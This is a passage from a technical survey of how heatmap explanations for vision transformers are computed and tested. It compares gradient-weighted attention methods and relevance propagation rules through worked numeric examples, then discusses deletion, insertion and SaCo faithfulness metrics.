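Both formulas use the same attention weights and gradients, but Grad-CAM averages each head's gradient over positions before multiplying. In the two-head example, averaging over the two patches gives the heads weights of 1 and −1 and a map of (0.5, −0.5), so Grad-CAM also locates the cat. It fails when the gradient changes sign within a head. If one head attends equally to both patches, with gradients of 2 and −2, the average is zero and Grad-CAM's map is blank, whereas the entry-by-entry formula gives (1, 0).

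For a single layer, the 2021 rule of Chefer and colleagues is LayerCAM with heads as channels, up to a constant factor. LayerCAM sets negative values to zero before multiplying gradients by activations, and the 2021 rule does so afterwards, but the order makes no difference because attention weights are never negative. Both methods can combine several layers, though only the 2021 rule multiplies matrices to follow a patch's influence from one layer to the next.

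### Leaving out the attention weight, or going back to the tokens

LeGrad uses the gradient without the attention weight. It sets negative gradients to zero, averages over heads and all query tokens, and then averages over layers. In the example this gives (1, 0). A patch with an attention weight of 0.001 would get the same value as one with 0.6 if their gradients were equal, so the map shows sensitivity rather than contribution. The supplement to the published version of *LeGrad* (2025) justifies the method with a first-order approximation. In this approximation, the gradient predicts how the class score responds to a small change in attention, so it supports reading the map only as sensitivity.

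LeGrad also changes which scores the map explains. At every layer, it applies the final classifier to the average of that layer's tokens and differentiates the resulting score. The network itself never computes most of these scores. This method avoids multiplying matrices across layers, but it assumes that a classifier trained on the network's final output also works on tokens from earlier layers.

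In their ablation, Bousselham and colleagues covered patches from the lowest score to the highest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. With ViT-L/14, using only the last layer's tokens and keeping negative gradients gave 47.81. Dropping negative gradients alone raised this to 49.32, using every layer alone raised it to 52.01, and doing both raised it to 54.48, so most of the gain came from using every layer. Averaging Grad-CAM over layers in the same way hardly improved it on the smaller ViT-B/16, which the researchers attribute to activations having different ranges in different layers.

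They also argue that gradients filter out the bright background patches that spoil attention maps, because those patches barely affect the class score. This can't hold for every network, since all the methods they tested on SigLIP, which matches images with captions, highlighted the background, including LeGrad. They had to compute a second map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and blank out the places where that map was bright.

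Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, went back to the tokens. Their method, CDAM, multiplies each normalized token entering the last attention layer by its own gradient and adds up the entries:

$$s_j = u_j\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_j}$$

This is HiResCAM applied to tokens, and it keeps the sign. Brocki and colleagues report that normalized tokens worked far better than unnormalized ones. This is expected because a patch token affects the logit here only through the normalization, and the product of an unnormalized token and its gradient is almost exactly zero, as it is in networks that average their tokens.

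Brocki and colleagues noticed that patches with zero attention always scored zero, even though the CDAM formula contains no attention matrix. The score is the sum of two terms. The first is attention times the relevance of the value vector, which is zero for a patch with no attention. The second covers changes in the attention weights themselves. When a patch's key changes, the softmax changes every attention weight by an amount proportional to that patch's own weight, so this term is also zero for a patch with no attention. For other patches it can be large, and CDAM is then not simply a reweighted attention map. Brocki and colleagues instead inferred that the second term must vanish for every patch, but they had no explanation for why it would.

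CDAM's scores are not exact contributions because the logit is not a linear function of these tokens. Two variants are meant to correct for this. Smooth CDAM averages 50 maps computed with noise added to the tokens, and Integrated CDAM averages the gradient over 50 steps between zero tokens and the real ones. On 1,000 photographs with several objects, the researchers blurred pixels in the order given by each map, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and measured the gap between the two logit curves. The gap was 632 for plain CDAM, 669 for the integrated version and 827 for the smooth one. In another test, they compared the summed scores inside random squares with the effect of blurring those squares, and smoothing made almost no difference (12.2 against 12.4). Adding noise seems to improve the ranking of pixels more than the accuracy of the scores' sizes.

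Brocki and colleagues tested class dependence directly by repeating the blurring on the same photographs with a map computed for the wrong object in the picture. CDAM's gap fell from 632 to about −107, so its ranking was partly reversed, as it should be if evidence for one object counts against the other. With the rule of Chefer and colleagues, the gap fell only from 643 to about 350. The gradient makes that map depend on the class, but much of the map still highlights whatever is important to any class in the image.

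### Weighting heads and choosing layers

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) uses the gradient only to weight each head. A head's weight is its share of the total gradient size, measured by the sum of absolute values (the L1 norm) or the root of the summed squares (L2). An adapted rollout then combines the weighted heads. This assumes that heads with large gradients are worth showing, but the norm discards the gradient's sign. In the two-head example, both heads have the same norm, so GMAR returns (0.35, 0.35) for both "cat" and "dog", the same result as without the gradient.

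Oddly, the printed algorithm also computes one set of head weights and applies it in every layer, although head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next. It also adds the identity after multiplying by each layer's attention matrix, rather than before, so it loses anything the class token collected in an early layer and then carried forward. The identity's main purpose is to represent this carried-forward information.

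On one network, a ViT-Large trained on small images, weighting the heads by gradient size improved both scores a little over plain rollout, which serves as the ablation. The deletion score fell from 12.17 to about 10.6 (lower is better), and the insertion score rose from 11.97 to about 12.15 (higher is better). The two norms used to measure gradient size gave nearly identical results.

Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *FocusViT*, combine this kind of head weight with the product of attention and positive gradient, so the gradient counts twice. They add the layers' maps instead of multiplying matrices, and leave out the early layers, which they consider noisy. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, had already proposed skipping the first few layers. *FocusViT* adds a way to choose the starting layer, which is to take the one that gives the best faithfulness score on validation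 images.

This is sensible if the score is good, but it makes the explanation depend on the chosen score as well as on the network. Ali and colleagues compare the finished method with others and report no ablation, so their results don't show whether the head weights or the choice of layers helped. Taken literally, the formula also flips the signs, because it uses the gradient of the loss, and the loss normally falls when the logit of the right class rises. The map for "cat" would then highlight the dog. Since the paper elsewhere describes sensitivity to class logits, this may be only a notation error.

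Other evidence on how many layers to use is mixed. In removal tests by Bousselham and colleagues, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while larger networks needed more. In their tests of locating objects, using more layers helped networks of every size, up to a plateau. The best number of layers seems to depend on the network and on whether the map is meant to be faithful to the network or to locate objects accurately.

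### Keeping the evidence against a class

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep the negative scores. Their method, BiCAM, multiplies each value vector by the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output, and by the attention weight. By the formula at the start of this section, this is again the product of attention and gradient, but only for the class token's row. BiCAM sums this product over heads and the last eight of twelve layers, without applying a ReLU. In the example, the scores become (1.2, −1.2), which marks the dog as evidence against "cat".

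BiCAM also softens the attention by dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, so its map is based on weights that the network did not use. If the class token puts its remaining 0.3 of attention on itself, head 1's weights of 0.6 and 0.1 become about 0.47 and 0.19.

For one layer and unsoftened attention, the methods treat the example as follows:

| Method | What it does with the gradient | Cat patch | Dog patch |
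|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | nothing | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GMAR | weights heads by its size | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM on heads | weights heads by its average | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues | multiplies entry by entry, drops negatives | 0.6 | 0 |
| FocusViT, using the logit | the same, and weights heads by its size | 0.6 | 0 |
| LeGrad | uses its positive part alone | 1 | 0 |
| BiCAM | multiplies entry by entry, keeps negatives | 1.2 | −1.2 |

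(Grad-CAM's values are before the final ReLU.)

In Su and Luo's ablation on photographs from PASCAL VOC, the best settings depended on whether the goal was localization or faithfulness. Using eight layers instead of all twelve raised the overlap with the object from 0.284 to 0.370 but lowered faithfulness from 0.4746 to 0.4626. A temperature of 3 gave the best faithfulness, 0.4900, but an overlap of 0.206. They chose eight layers and a temperature of 2, the best settings for localization.

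Su and Luo did not separately test the effect of keeping negative values in BiCAM. LeGrad's supplement reports such a test for LeGrad. As negative gradients were gradually restored, the removal score on ViT-L/14 fell steadily from 54.48 to 52.01. This is evidence against keeping them in LeGrad, but it is weaker evidence about BiCAM, because LeGrad averages over many rows and layers, where positive and negative values can cancel. The negative regions in BiCAM's maps overlap somewhat with the other labelled objects in an image (0.26 on VOC and 0.11 on the harder COCO photographs), so they are not just noise. But Su and Luo caution that a negative score describes the effect of a tiny change, not what would happen if the object were absent.

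### Why the scores do not add up to the logit

Multiplying a value by its gradient gives an exact contribution only when the output is a linear function of that value. In the last layer, the signed products for all tokens and heads add up to the gradient times the output of attention. This sum only approximates that output's contribution, because an MLP and normalizations follow, and it leaves out what the class token already contained. The rule also drops negative values, so its map no longer adds up to even this estimate. In the example, the signed products add up to zero, while the rule's map adds up to 0.6.

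Accumulating over layers makes the scores harder to interpret. A gradient in layer 3 already includes the effect of every later layer, and the rule then multiplies it by the gradients of those layers. Suppose one patch reaches the class token through a single attention step and scores 0.3, while another goes through two steps and scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Doubling all the weights and biases of the final classifier doubles every logit and every gradient. The network still ranks the classes as before, but the patches now score 0.6 and 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, so their order has reversed. Methods that sum over layers, such as BiCAM, do not have this problem.

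A more basic difficulty is that the sign of an attention gradient can differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Their maps can therefore differ too, and a patch can be evidence against the class in one and neutral in the other. Adding the same vector to every value in a head, and subtracting its effect from the bias that comes after the head, leaves the network's output the same for every image, because attention weights sum to 1. But it changes each attention gradient in that head by the same amount. If the amount is 2 in head 2, its gradients for "cat" go from (0, −2) to (2, 0). The evidence against "cat" disappears, the rule's map changes from (0.6, 0) to (0.7, 0), and BiCAM's changes from (1.2, −1.2) to (1.4, 0).

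The baseline problem recurs here because the product compares a patch's value vector with a vector of zeros, and nothing in the network makes zero a natural reference. This change doesn't affect CDAM, but moving the normalization's learned shift into the next layer's biases can alter CDAM's scores in the same way. Taking the gradient before the softmax would remove the dependence on the value bias, because that gradient compares each value vector with the average that the class token receives. The products of attention and relative value would then always sum to zero over all tokens, so they could show which patches scored above average but not how much each patch contributed to the logit.

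## Relevance propagation through attention layers

The gradient-weighted scores in the previous section don't add up to the logit. Relevance propagation tries to produce scores that do. It starts with the logit at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance, the share of the logit it received, among its inputs by a fixed rule, until the relevance reaches the patches or pixels. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced this method as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015, before transformers existed. The original rule does not suit some of the operations in attention layers, and researchers still disagree about how to divide the relevance there.

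### The rule for a linear layer

Suppose a layer computes $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j$. Input j contributed $z_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$ to output i, so it gets the same fraction of that output's relevance:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{y_i}\,R_i$$

To check that nothing goes missing, add up the shares of all the inputs and swap the two sums:

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_i \frac{R_i}{y_i}\sum_j z_{ij} = \sum_i R_i$$

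The last step works because the contributions to output i add up to $y_i$. This property is called conservation. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same short proof and points out that a chain of conserving layers is also conserving. The scores at the input therefore add up to the logit.

Real layers usually have a bias as well, which takes its own share of the relevance. Another complication is that $y_i$ can be close to zero, which makes the shares enormous, so software adds a small constant ε to the denominator (the ε-rule). Large contributions that nearly cancel cause a similar problem. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9 to an output of 1, and that output has a relevance of 1, their shares are 10 and −9. The γ-rule reduces such swings by giving extra weight to positive contributions. For an output above zero, it is

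$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma\, z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k \left(z_{ik} + \gamma\, z_{ik}^{+}\right)}\,R_i$$

where $z^+$ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.25, the shares become about 3.6 and −2.6. As γ grows, they approach 1 and 0. Each of these pairs adds up to 1.

Convolutional networks with ReLUs suit this procedure well. A ReLU either passes a number through unchanged or blocks it, so the relevance of its output can go directly to its input. Convolution and average pooling are linear, residual connections only add, and batch normalization multiplies by and adds fixed numbers after training. Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) proved in *LibraGrad* that in any network built from such parts, multiplying each input and each bias by its gradient and summing the results gives exactly the output. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so a rule that keeps only positive weights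 produces no negative shares in the layers after a ReLU, which avoids the cancellation problem.

### What products and normalization do to the total

In an attention layer, both the weights and the values depend on the image, and the layer multiplies them. The simplest case is y = uv with u = 2 and v = 3, so the output is 6:

| Rule | Share of u | Share of v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
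| Even split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Hold u fixed | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Normalization has the opposite problem. For $y = x_1/|x|$ with x = (3, 4), the length |x| is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is 0.128 for the first entry and −0.096 for the second. Multiplying each by its entry gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. If we hold the length fixed at 5, the products are 0.6 and 0.

Both errors arise because the sum of gradient times input measures how fast the output grows when all the inputs grow by the same proportion. If every input grows by 1%, a linear function without a bias grows by 1%, a product of two inputs by about 2%, and a normalized value not at all. The sum therefore equals the output in the first case, twice the output in the second, and zero in the third.

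*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives both effects for real transformer layers. Layer normalization adds a tiny constant to the variance and divides by the square root of the sum. The fraction of relevance that remains is the constant divided by that sum, or about one millionth for a constant of $10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1. The error in an attention head is less regular because a token influences both what it passes on and how much attention it gets. Under simplifying assumptions, this error depends on the covariance between the tokens and their scores before the softmax, so an explanation can overstate the relevance of some heads and understate that of others.

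In ViT-B/16, no residual connection bypasses the final normalization, so the total relevance from gradient times input drops to nearly zero in the backward step through that layer. The total can move away from zero again at earlier layers. For example, a residual connection might split a total of zero into 5 on the skip path and −5 on the attention branch. The normalization at the start of that branch removes almost all of the −5, but the 5 on the skip path remains. The patch scores can therefore sum to almost any value.

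### Relevance inside a rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed an early remedy in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class instead of its logit, and in linear layers it ignores negative contributions. Where the network multiplies or adds two sets of activations u and v, it first computes gradient-based shares and then rescales them. If the shares of u and v have totals $R^u$ and $R^v$, and the incoming relevance is R, the new totals are

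$$\bar R^u = \frac{|R^u|}{|R^u|+|R^v|}\,R, \qquad \bar R^v = \frac{|R^v|}{|R^u|+|R^v|}\,R$$

For the product of 2 and 3, this turns 6 and 6 into 3 and 3.

The rescaling also prevents residual connections from producing very large relevance values. Suppose a connection adds 1,001 and −1,000, and the result has a relevance of 1. The unscaled shares are 1,001 and −1,000, which conserve relevance but would dominate the map. After rescaling, they are about 0.5 each. This is much more stable, but the branch that lowered the output now receives about half of the relevance, with a positive sign.

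The finished map doesn't conserve relevance anyway. Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply the relevance of each head's attention matrix by its gradient, then combine the layers in the same way as in their later rule, which uses the attention weights instead of their relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that relevance times gradient is close to a squared relevance. In the two-head example from the previous section, the dog patch had an attention weight of 0.6 in the second head and a gradient of −2 for "cat". If its relevance were attention times gradient, it would be −1.2, and multiplying by −2 again would give 2.4, so evidence against "cat" would count as evidence for it. The actual relevance comes from different rules, so the sign may differ in a real network, but the formula doesn't prevent this error. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's later rule does, because attention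 weights are never negative.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

*XAI for Transformers* proposes a simpler solution, which later papers call conservative propagation. It treats each attention weight and each normalization's divisor as a constant for the image being explained. Each attention head then becomes a linear layer, so the rule from the start of this section applies. To implement this, a programmer stops gradients from passing through these constants and computes gradient times input as usual, which takes no longer than computing an ordinary gradient.

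Suppose the class token puts attention weights of 0.75 on patch A and 0.25 on patch B, and both patches have a value of 4. The head outputs 4, and relevance propagation with the attention weights held fixed assigns 3 to A and 1 to B. If B's value is 0 instead, the output is 3, and the patches get 3 and 0. But if B were not there, all the attention would go to A and the output would be 4. B lowered the output by drawing attention away from A, yet its score is zero because the scores include only what each patch contributes through its value, not its effect on the attention weights.

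Fixing the attention weights also solves a problem from the previous section, where adding the same vector to every value in a head could reverse the sign of attention gradients without changing the predictions. When the weights are fixed, this change affects only the biases, so gradient times input gives each patch the same share of relevance as before.

The 2022 rules did not cover the MLPs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. The MLPs in vision transformers usually use an activation called GELU, which multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. This is another product, so plain gradients get its total wrong too.

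LibraGrad extends the same idea to every such operation. It holds the gates fixed along with the attention weights and normalization divisors. In some newer networks, which multiply two branches inside the MLP, it halves each branch's gradient. The corrected gradients can replace the ordinary ones in other methods, including Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the output and the sum of the scores on 100 images and seven large networks. With LibraGrad's corrections and the shares of all biases included, the gap was 0.0 on every network. The average gap was 8.3 for plain gradient times input, 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for conservative propagation. The average for conservative propagation comes mostly from one network, EVA2-S, where the gap was 1,233. That network's MLPs multiply two branches, so a doubling in every layer may explain part of the gap. The biases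 probably account for much of the rest, because the other methods leave out their shares. The smaller gap for gradient times input doesn't make it a better explanation, since a blank map would have a gap no larger than the output.

Mehri and colleagues' results suggest that making the scores add up exactly to the logit matters less than the corrections used to achieve this. On EVA2-S, their recommended map scored 79.4 for agreement with object outlines. Leaving out the biases reduced this only to 79.2, whereas leaving out the normalization correction reduced it to 72.1 and using ordinary gradients reduced it to 51.5. The recommended map also sums the maps of all layers, so its scores don't add up to the logit even with the biases included, and the version with a gap of 0.0 is a different one.

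Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, arrive at almost the same corrections by another route. They write each layer as a matrix-like operation L that depends on its input X, plus a bias:

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

The derivative of F has two parts. One is L(X) itself, and the other describes how L changes when X changes slightly. DAVE drops the second part, which for an attention layer means holding the attention weights fixed. Wróbel and colleagues argue that the dropped part measures sensitivity to tiny changes and can obscure the operation the layer performed on the image.

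Pixel-level maps computed this way still show grid patterns from the patch edges. DAVE reduces these by repeating the calculation on slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the image. It realigns each result with the original image, averages the results and multiplies the average by the original pixels. Patterns tied to the patch grid tend to average out, while those that move with the object remain. The averaging also breaks conservation, because coefficients computed for the altered copies multiply the original pixels.

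Wróbel and colleagues show an example in which DAVE highlights the same features after a rotation of 5 degrees and a small shift, while AttnLRP and LeGrad do not. DAVE averages over small rotations and shifts, so we should expect this result, and it is only weak evidence that DAVE describes the network better.

### Sending relevance back through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues wanted an explanation that also covers the queries and keys, which get nothing when attention is fixed. AttnLRP keeps the fixed normalization but splits the product of attention weights and values evenly. For a product, the even split is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. (A Shapley value is an input's average effect when one adds the inputs in every possible order.) AttnLRP then sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores that produced them. If $x_i$ is a score before the softmax,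 $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance of that weight, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i\left(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\right)$$

The rule comes from replacing the softmax with a linear approximation around the current scores. The approximation's constant term receives the relevance that is not assigned to the scores.

The constant can take a lot. In the example with two patches of equal value, the weights 0.75 and 0.25 could come from scores of about 1.1 and 0. The output of 4 splits into 2 for the values and 2 for the weights, and the weights' part divides into 1.5 and 0.5. The softmax rule then gives

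$$1.1\,(1.5 - 0.75\cdot 2) = 0, \qquad 0\,(0.5 - 0.25\cdot 2) = 0$$

so half of the relevance never reaches the patches. In a sense this is reasonable, because it made no difference how the network divided its attention between two patches with the same value. But a map of the patches now adds up to 2 instead of 4.

Achtibat and colleagues justify the constant by pointing out that a softmax produces equal weights, not zeros, when all its scores are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. They also found that assigning all the relevance to the scores can be numerically unstable. A score of exactly zero may receive a nonzero share, and the next step back then divides by that zero. In an example from the language model LLaMa 2, two such variants produced relevances of around $10^{15}$, compared with a range of −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and for fixed attention.

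The methods differ mainly in how they treat three operations:

| Method | Attention weight times value | Softmax | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | full share to each | ordinary gradient | ordinary gradient |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's first method | rescales both to keep the total | passes relevance back unchanged | passes relevance back unchanged |
| Conservative propagation, LibraGrad, DAVE | everything to the value | receives nothing | holds the divisor fixed |
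| AttnLRP | half to each | linear approximation with a constant | holds the divisor fixed |

For vision transformers, the treatment of the softmax may matter less than the propagation rule used in the ordinary linear layers. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal test on ViT-B/16, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and fixed attention 6.06 when both used the γ-rule, but fixed attention scored only 2.53 with the ε-rule. They suggest skipping the softmax in vision transformers if speed is a priority, and their argument for propagating relevance through it is based mostly on language models.

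### Does AttnLRP conserve relevance?

The AttnLRP paper presents conservation as one of the method's foundations. Nishankar and colleagues dispute this in the HiLRP paper. In their ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while holding the attention weights fixed kept 82%. They therefore call the softmax version "a contrast-enhanced heuristic" and use fixed attention by default.

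The two groups define conservation differently. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that relevance assigned to the constant "technically violates" conservation, since no earlier layer receives it. They still consider conservation preserved because the original LRP treats a bias as another unit that can hold relevance. Under HiLRP's definition, only relevance that continues back towards the image counts as conserved.

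The stricter count seems more useful for a heatmap, which has no place to show a constant. The looser count is also very easy to satisfy, because any function equals its linear approximation plus a remainder. If the remainder counts as a recipient, every linear approximation conserves relevance, however little reaches the patches.

The values 0.29 and 0.82 support only limited conclusions, because the paper's main text doesn't name the network they come from. Even 0.82 is well below 1. HiLRP's pixel maps fall further short. Nishankar and colleagues report that their totals are between one sixth and four fifths of the logit, although their own table includes a value as low as 0.13. They attribute the shortfall to the γ-rule in the first layers, but they also state that this rule conserves relevance for any γ. Their guarantee of exact conservation applies only to tokens and excludes the relevance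 assigned to biases.

Nishankar and colleagues also found a trade-off between localization and conservation on ViT-B, where the softmax rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error. In their main benchmark, the brightest pixel fell on the object in 78% of ViT-B images with AttnLRP and 70% with HiLRP. On DeiT-B, which has the same basic design but different training, HiLRP did better, with 90% to AttnLRP's 84%. The benchmark used only 100 images, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method localizes better.

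*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two treatments of attention by how well each word's relevance matches the effect of masking that word alone. The tests used BERT classifiers for film reviews. On a dataset of short reviews, the correlation between relevance and the change in the logit was 0.52 with fixed attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Fixing attention in only some layers helped most when those were the middle and later layers.

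You et al. suggest that the linear approximation of the softmax causes the problem. Several large but similar scores produce nearly equal weights, and the gradient there is a poor guide to the effect of removing one of the tokens. This explanation seems plausible and gives some support to holding attention fixed. But the evidence comes from text, and masking a word can itself disrupt the predictions of a network that has rarely seen such sentences.

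### Relevance that belongs to a position

Each token contains a position embedding, so some relevance belongs to position rather than to a pixel or an ordinary bias. If a token entering the first layer of ViT-B/16 has a relevance of 0.5, 0.3 might belong to the patch's contents and 0.2 to its position. A map drawn on the pixels shows only the 0.3. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers overlook the position's share, and so break conservation and miss what the network learned from position and structure.

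The conservation check in *XAI for Transformers* would not have detected the loss, because it summed the token scores after the position embeddings had been added, when the total still included both parts.

It is less clear where a heatmap should show the relevance of a position embedding. Adding it to the patch would make the patch brighter because of where it is rather than what it contains. The embedding is also the same for every image, so it acts like a bias that doesn't depend on the pixels. Its effect may be modest for ordinary photographs, since a ViT-B/16 trained without position embeddings was only slightly less accurate. But a network trained with them could still rely on them heavily, and position could matter much more in medical images, where the same organ usually appears in the same place.

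### Many maps with the same total

Even perfect conservation requires only that the 196 scores of a ViT-B/16 map add up to the logit. Giving every patch 1/196 of the logit would satisfy this for every image, whatever the patches contain. Conservation at every layer is stricter, but it still allows different ways of dividing the relevance at each step. The shares of 10 and −9, 3.6 and −2.6, and 1 and 0 from the start of this section all satisfy it for their layer.

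You and colleagues give the example $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If a network first multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$, splitting the relevance of each product evenly between its two factors gives shares of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$, the shares are 12, 6 and 6. If it multiplied all three in a single step, AttnLRP's rule for a product of three factors would give 8 to each. The function is the same in all three cases, and the shares always add up to 24.

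To test whether this matters beyond a toy formula, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax on handwritten digits. Without the softmax, one can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same predictions, but AttnLRP's maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. The example still shows that a conserving map can depend on how someone wrote the program as well as on what the network computes.

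Conservation can conflict with another natural measure of importance, the effect of removing a factor. Setting any one of the three factors to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 24, and the three effects add up to 72. The relevances in a conserving map must add up to 24, so they can't all equal the removal effects. The 24 has to be divided among three factors that were all necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide it.

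The total is more useful for finding mistakes. Nishankar and colleagues describe an easy one to make with *timm*, a popular library of image networks. It has its own versions of some normalization layers, which a correction applied to the standard layer can miss. The relevance within each token then sums to exactly zero. The program still runs without an error, and the heatmap still has a brightest point, which may well lie on the object. HiLRP therefore stops if it finds a normalization layer without the correction. In other software, a total of zero for a confident prediction would be a sign of the same mistake, as long as the scores are summed before the map is rescaled for display.

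## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests miss

Heatmaps can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody knows which parts of a photograph a network such as ResNet-50 used. Most tests instead remove the parts of the image that a heatmap scores highly and measure how the network's output changes.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularized two tests of this kind. For the deletion score, one replaces pixels with a constant value, starting with those that score highest on the map, and plots the probability of the class as the image disappears. If $p_c(x_t)$ is the probability after removing a fraction t of the pixels, the score is the area under the curve:

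$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_t)\,dt$$

In the deletion test, a lower area under the probability curve is better, because the probability should fall quickly once the evidence is gone. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the order that deletion removes them, so a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted tests that don't depend on human annotation, because comparing a map with a hand-drawn box measures localization rather than faithfulness.

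The insertion and deletion tests use different fills for practical reasons. Insertion uses a blurred canvas because an oval patch of image on a plain one has sharp edges, and a classifier can mistake it for a balloon. Deletion doesn't use blur because blurring a small region removes too little, since a good classifier can often fill in the details from the surroundings. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other only because "missing" means something different in each.

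The tests also use different images. Deletion's first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion's stay close to the blurred or blank one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason and points out that insertion favours spread-out maps, which reveal a little of everything early. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps largely determine both scores.

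Another test removes the least important pixels first. If the map is good, the prediction should hold for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. Removing the most important pixels first checks whether the top of the ranking matters, while the reverse order checks whether the map overlooked anything. The two orders can give opposite results. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that integrated gradients did best on three tests that removed the most important pixels first and worst on the one that used the reverse order.

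The direction of a score is easy to get wrong. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) states that a higher area is better for pixel flipping, a form of deletion, but its own explanation of the test implies that a lower area is better.

### What SaCo adds to the ranking

The deletion test uses only the order of a map's scores. Suppose one map scores three regions 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The first map marks one region as decisive, while the second marks all three as about equally important. Both rank the regions identically, so the test removes them in the same order and gives both maps the same result.

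Wu and colleagues designed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to take the sizes into account. They sort the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. They replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour, leave the rest intact, and record the drop in the predicted class's probability, $\Delta_i$. If $s_i$ is the sum of the map's scores in group i, and the groups run from highest to lowest, then

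$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \Delta_i \ge \Delta_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pair in the right order adds the difference between its scores, and a pair in the wrong order subtracts it. The result lies between −1 and 1. For the two maps above, it depends on what happens when we remove each region:

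| Drops for regions 1, 2 and 3 | SaCo for (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) | SaCo for (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the first map gave region 1 a high score that turned out to be wrong, so it is penalized. In the second row, it misordered only two regions with nearly equal scores, so the penalty is very small.

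The first row shows a limitation of SaCo, which is 1 whenever every pair is in the right order, whatever the sizes of the scores. If the true drops were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, the map that credits almost everything to region 1 would still score 1. SaCo uses the sizes of the scores to set how heavily it penalizes ranking mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether those sizes are right.

Removing the groups separately does solve another problem, which is that cumulative removal can give even a random map a high score. Wu and colleagues removed groups cumulatively, as deletion does, from a photograph of a linnet, using three maps, one of which was random noise. With all three, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that, so the ordinary removal score was high for every map. SaCo gave the random map a score near zero, which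 we should expect because a random map puts a pair of groups in the right order about half the time.

Across three datasets and three vision transformers, the rank correlation between SaCo and four older tests was only about 0.2, compared with 0.48 among the older tests. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the others do not. That may be true, but a noisy test would also correlate weakly with the others.

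The number of groups can also change which method does better. With five groups, Partial LRP, a form of relevance propagation, beat the attention-based method ATTCAT by 0.46 to 0.32, but with 20 groups, ATTCAT beat Partial LRP by 0.36 to 0.23.

### A correlation that hardly separated the methods

Faithfulness correlation, from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), does use the sizes of the scores. One picks a random subset S of the pixels, always of the same size, and replaces it with a baseline value. One then records the drop in the network's output and the sum of the map's scores over S. After many draws, the test computes the Pearson correlation between the two lists. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the definition, which in slightly simpler notation is

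$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\left(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\right)$$

where $\phi_j$ is the score of pixel j and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without S. If we remove the three regions one at a time and the drops are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32, the correlation is 0.88 for the map that credits almost everything to region 1 and 0.98 for the more even map. The test at least prefers the right one.

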